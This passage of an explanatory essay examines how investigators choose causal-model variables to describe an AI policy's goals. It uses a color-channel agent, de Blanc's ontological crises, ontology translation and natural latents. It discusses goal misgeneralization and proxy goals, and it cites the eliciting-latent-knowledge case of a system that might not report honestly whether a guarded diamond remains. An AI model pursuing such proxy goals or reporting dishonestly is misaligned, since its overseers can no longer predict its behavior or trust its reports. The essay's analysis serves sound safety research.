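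An invented example with a heated room shows the difficulty. Let O be the outdoor temperature, I the indoor temperature, and H the difference between them, so that I = O + H. Suppose O and H vary independently. One modeler draws an arrow from O to I and treats H as noise. Another draws an arrow from H to I and treats O as noise. Both diagrams fit passive data perfectly, and they are equally simple, since each has one arrow and independent noise terms.

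An experiment may not settle which pair of variables to use. On a day when the outdoor temperature O is 5°C and the indoor temperature I is 15°C, the difference H is 10°C. Someone then sets a thermostat to 20°C, which raises H to 15°C while O stays at 5°C. A modeler who uses O and I sees a clean intervention on I, but one who uses H and I can object that the thermostat changed both variables. In the second modeler's diagram, a clean intervention that raises I to 20°C leaves H at 10°C, so the outdoor air would have to warm to 10°C.

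The two modelers agree about every temperature but disagree about which actions change only one variable. Interventional data will support one description over the other only if there is some other reason to treat certain actions as changing only one variable.

One reply appeals to what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular version, in which a particular green emerald would still have been green if no one had observed it, but would not have been grue. In the heated room, the equivalent reply is that thermostats don't affect the weather. That is surely right, but it relies on physics, not on the data the two modelers share. A more practical reply uses Woodward's criterion that people should be able to change the variables separately. If thermostats are the tools available, O and I are more useful than H and I.

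These replies work well for color channels, because an image editor can change an object's green value without changing its red value, and the network receives the two as separate inputs. They work less well for directions in a network's activations. A researcher can set any direction as easily as any other, so the ability to intervene gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

### Simplifying and intervening in either order

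A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a simpler one under which interventions give matching results in both. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, the 2017 paper that discussed the conflicting cholesterol results, gives a formal condition for this. Let τ translate states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and let ω do the same for interventions. Then for every intervention i under consideration,

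τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

Intervening and then simplifying the model must give the same result as simplifying it and then intervening. In practice, according to the forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, an intervention on a high-level variable has to translate into interventions on low-level variables that people can control.

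In the running example, suppose one object is dark yellow, with channel values of (180, 180, 0), and the other is painted in four different colors.

| Rival's color | What the policy takes | Rival in the old diagram | Rival's green value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (255, 0, 0) | the dark yellow object | not yellow | 0 |
| Blue (0, 0, 255) | the dark yellow object | not yellow | 0 |
| Cyan (0, 255, 255) | the rival | not yellow | 255 |
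| White (255, 255, 255) | the rival | not yellow | 255 |

The old diagram represents all four interventions as "make the rival not yellow", but they have two different results, so no rule for the policy's choice in that diagram can match them all. With green values added to the diagram, the rule "take the object with the higher green value" matches every row.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019, partly because the original left the modeler so free to choose which interventions to compare. If the modeler here had used that freedom to compare only red and blue rivals, "not yellow" would have passed.

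### Adding the node

The green value needs parents, an arrow to the decision, and a place in a utility function.

An object's paint determines its red, green and blue values, so each object gets a paint node that is the parent of three channel nodes. The channels vary together, so without the paint node their noise terms would be dependent, and a structural causal model requires independent noise terms. If the lighting varied, it would be another parent of all three channels.

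The agent sees the whole screen, so every channel node has an arrow into its decision. These arrows show only what information is available to the agent, so the claim that this policy ignores red and blue belongs in the decision rule.

The designers' utility U is 1 if the agent takes the object with yellow paint and 0 otherwise, so it has arrows from the paint nodes and the decision. The candidate utility Ũ is the green value of the object taken, so it has arrows from the two green nodes and the decision. Kenton and colleagues take an agent's utility to be the sum of its utility nodes, so a diagram with both U and Ũ would describe an agent that pursues both. Two separate diagrams, one with each utility, are clearer.

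Using paint also avoids a logical conflict. If "yellow" meant a certain combination of channel values, a yellow object could not have a green value of 0, so the two variables would not be logically independent. With separate nodes, an investigator can edit the agent's screen so that an object with yellow paint has a green value of 0. The object then looks red to the agent but still earns the reward. In McDonald's terms, this requires a modal profile that includes edited screens.

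The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization now apply to this policy. In training, the rival is always red, so U and Ũ have the same optimal policy, and the environment is ambiguous between them in Friedl and colleagues' sense. Painting the rival cyan is an intervention on a named node, and under this intervention every optimal policy for Ũ takes the cyan object and earns nothing. Ũ therefore substantially diverges from U, and by Lemma 1, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The designers could not have stated any of this with the old diagram, because it had no variable they could use to define Ũ.

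### Predictions for new colors

Total brightness, the sum of the three channel values, explains the evidence so far as well as green values do, so the evidence doesn't establish that the policy uses the green channel. Red totals 255, dark yellow 360, and pure yellow and cyan 510 each, which is the same order as their green values, with the same tie. Total brightness also fits every row of the table above, since blue totals 255 and white 765.

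An investigator can separate the two candidates by choosing pairs of colors on which they disagree.

| Pair | Green value predicts | Total brightness predicts | "Yellow" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta (255, 0, 255) or dark yellow (180, 180, 0) | dark yellow | magenta | dark yellow |
| Pure green (0, 255, 0) or dark yellow (180, 180, 0) | pure green | dark yellow | dark yellow |
| Dark green (0, 120, 0) or red (255, 0, 0) | dark green | red | no preference |

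The investigator should write the predictions down before running the policy. Otherwise they can easily adjust the candidate to fit the results, for instance by giving a little weight to the red channel.

If a utility gives each object a single number, the policy's rankings should also be consistent. A policy that takes cyan over yellow and yellow over purple should take cyan over purple. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and describe one that violated this rule for those three colors. Its preferences were so weak that they attribute the violation to chance.

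Their explanation is that agents detect the goal through particular color channels, and it passed one test on new conditions. A gray background makes a line of any pure color visible in all three channels. When agents were trained on gray backgrounds, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared, as predicted. But the explanation failed to predict how agents trained on a red line would choose between a yellow line and a red gem. The channels therefore belong in a diagram of those agents, but a utility based only on channels would leave some of their behavior unexplained.

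### When the policy's variables have no clean translation

The green value is easy to add because people already have a name for it. A policy might instead depend on a quantity that no short formula in human terms can express. This is one form of ontology mismatch.

Paul Christiano and colleagues made the problem prominent in their original report on eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, but the system may predict what the cameras will show using quantities that don't include a diamond. According to Friedl and colleagues, Christiano's team wanted a training strategy that would produce honest reports however the system came to represent the world. In Friedl and colleagues' own version, each question names one variable, which works only because they assume the agent and its developers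 share a list of variables.

In their drone example, an easier problem remains. A human and a drone receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can interpret them to tell how large a nearby object is. The human has the concept of size but doesn't know the object's size, so size is a latent variable rather than a missing one.

### De Blanc's translation between models

An agent's goal can also stop matching the agent's own model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies agents that replace their model and must then reinterpret their goals. For example, a programmer might define a goal about temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, the new model may not represent atoms as distinct objects.

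De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives probabilities for how an action changes the state and for what the agent senses in each state. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and another map back, both of which can be probabilistic.

A computer adjusts the maps until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. One can then translate a state into the other model, apply an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly the right answer. The models should also predict similar sensations. The old utility then gives every new state s a value:

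U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. The best of ten runs matched the new corridor's ends with the old corridor's ends and divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The right end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, which seems right.

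Some goals would be harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. Someone would then have to decide whether standing in the middle square half-satisfies the original goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions.

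An investigator who translates the green-channel goal into the old diagram can mispredict the policy's choices. Suppose a share r of rivals are red, with a green value of 0, and the rest are cyan, with a value of 255. A "not yellow" object has an average green value of 255(1 − r), compared with 180 for a dark yellow one. If half the rivals are red, the average is 127.5, so the translated goal implies always taking the yellow object, but the policy takes it only half the time. An investigator can always translate one description into another probabilistically, but the translation may be useless for predicting individual choices.

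### Linear translations between features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation between an AI system's features and a human's, in order to interpret human feedback correctly. In their framework, a human's ontology λ assigns a list of feature strengths to every possible course of behavior ξ. The human's values are weights on these features. The AI system has its own ontology λ̂, usually with many more features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that satisfies, for every ξ,

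Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ)

If Ψ also correctly translates what the human believes about each observation, the AI system's features can represent anything the human values. Lang and Forré compare Ψ to a sparse autoencoder, which maps a network's activations to features that people can interpret.

They propose using a large pretrained model to supply λ̂, but call this preliminary. The most speculative part is simulating the beliefs of a human who may misunderstand the behavior. For this, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

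An exact translation guarantees that the human's values can be expressed in the AI system's ontology, but not that a policy's goal can be expressed in the human's. Suppose the AI system's features are the red and green values of the object it takes, and the human's only feature is their sum. Then Ψ = (1 1) is an exact translation. If the human gives the sum a weight of w, the AI system can represent this by giving each channel a weight of w. But a policy whose goal depends only on green has weights of 0 on red and 1 on green, and no choice of w produces those.

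This direction suits Lang and Forré's purpose, which is to recover what the human values. An investigator who wants to describe a proxy goal needs the opposite guarantee, that every distinction the goal depends on is preserved in the translation into human features. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this either, because its named features may leave out something the goal depends on.

An investigator who can't name the relevant quantity could still add an unnamed node, measured as the strength of some direction in the network's activations. Such a node can improve predictions, because the investigator can read its value on any screen before the policy acts. But the node is part of the policy's own computation, so the investigator learns little from it about which changes in the world would raise or lower its value. Those are the changes that matter for predicting how the policy will behave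 under a distribution shift.

### Natural abstractions

Mismatch would matter less if different learners tended to arrive at the same variables. John Wentworth has called this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, and has worked with David Lorell on a mathematical version that uses natural latents. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent for them if it satisfies two conditions:

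- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin is nearly a natural latent for two batches of a thousand flips. We can estimate the bias well from either batch, and once we know it, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other.

Two agents might converge on such a variable for the following reason. Suppose one agent uses a variable Λ that satisfies mediation, and another uses a variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. By redundancy, Λ′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. By mediation, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent once Λ is known. Since they are always equal, they can be independent only if they are constant once Λ is known, so Λ determines Λ′. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, so they are the same up to relabeling.

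The argument holds only if both agents agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into the same parts. Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell have worked on versions that allow for small errors.

Natural latents are of limited help with proxy goals. Let X₁ and X₂ be the left and right halves of an object painted a single color, with a random surface texture that is independent between the halves. The paint color is a natural latent because either half reveals it (redundancy) and the halves are independent once it is known (mediation). The green value satisfies redundancy but not mediation, since the halves also share their red and blue values. So the paint color determines the green value, as the argument requires, but it also determines whether the object is yellow. A policy and its designers could share the variable "paint color"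 completely and still have different goals, because the theorem doesn't determine which function of the shared variable an agent will pursue.

Critics also object that these theorems describe probability distributions and don't show that a trained network must use natural latents. The experimental evidence is mixed. Lang and Forré point to substantial work suggesting that large pretrained models represent many human concepts linearly, which supports the idea that people and networks share variables.

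Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents are evidence against strong convergence. The 512 agents trained to reach a white line had the same network design and task, but two of them did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another strongly preferred blue lines. An agent from a different group, trained only on red lines, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

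This may be an unfair test of the hypothesis. An agent trained on white lines against a black background doesn't need to learn more than one channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their environment may be too simple to teach meaningful generalizations. More varied training would probably make agents' variables more alike. But goal misgeneralization arises when training is not varied enough, so convergence is least dependable in the cases where goals misgeneralize.

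### Whether a policy has one correct goal variable

Investigators who compare candidate variables such as green value and total brightness usually assume that one of them is right, but not everyone accepts this.

On one view, the correct goal variable is whichever predicts behavior best. This follows Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which Kenton and colleagues summarize as the view that an agent is something whose behavior we can usefully understand as trying to optimize an objective. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness in a similar spirit. On this view, if two candidates predicted behavior equally well in every possible situation, neither would be the real goal any more than the other.

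On the other view, a goal is a fact about the network's mechanism. The network either compares green values or does something else, even if nobody can tell from its choices. Suppose one policy compares green values, while another looks up its choice in a table that lists every tested pair of colors. They behave identically in all the tests, but only the first gives us reason to expect the same pattern for a new pair.

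Kenton and colleagues object to a related definition, on which a system is an agent if an objective helps to compress a description of its behavior. Because this definition depends only on behavior, it could count their pipe-blocking rock as an agent. Their own intervention test avoids this, but it usually identifies the training process as the agent, which doesn't show what a frozen policy is pursuing. Inspecting the network may not show this either, since several algorithms can fit the same network.

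Some positions fall between these views. Woodward accepts that the right variables depend on the aim of an inquiry, such as explanation or prediction, but holds that once the aim is fixed, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, but later dropped this relativity from the most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relative definition, starting from the aim of reasoning about how people could deliberately change things.

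If the candidate variables agree in every situation the policy could meet, I would not insist on a single correct one for predicting the policy's behavior. The mechanism matters when someone has to predict beyond the tested cases, which safety work nearly always requires.

More than one diagram of the same system can be correct. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic estimates future reward and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A modeler can accurately draw the actor and critic as two agents with different utilities, or as a single agent. But a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong, because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward.

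In the original CoinRun system, the critic and the actor learned different proxies, so "the wall" is a reasonable variable for describing the critic but a poor one for predicting where the character will go.
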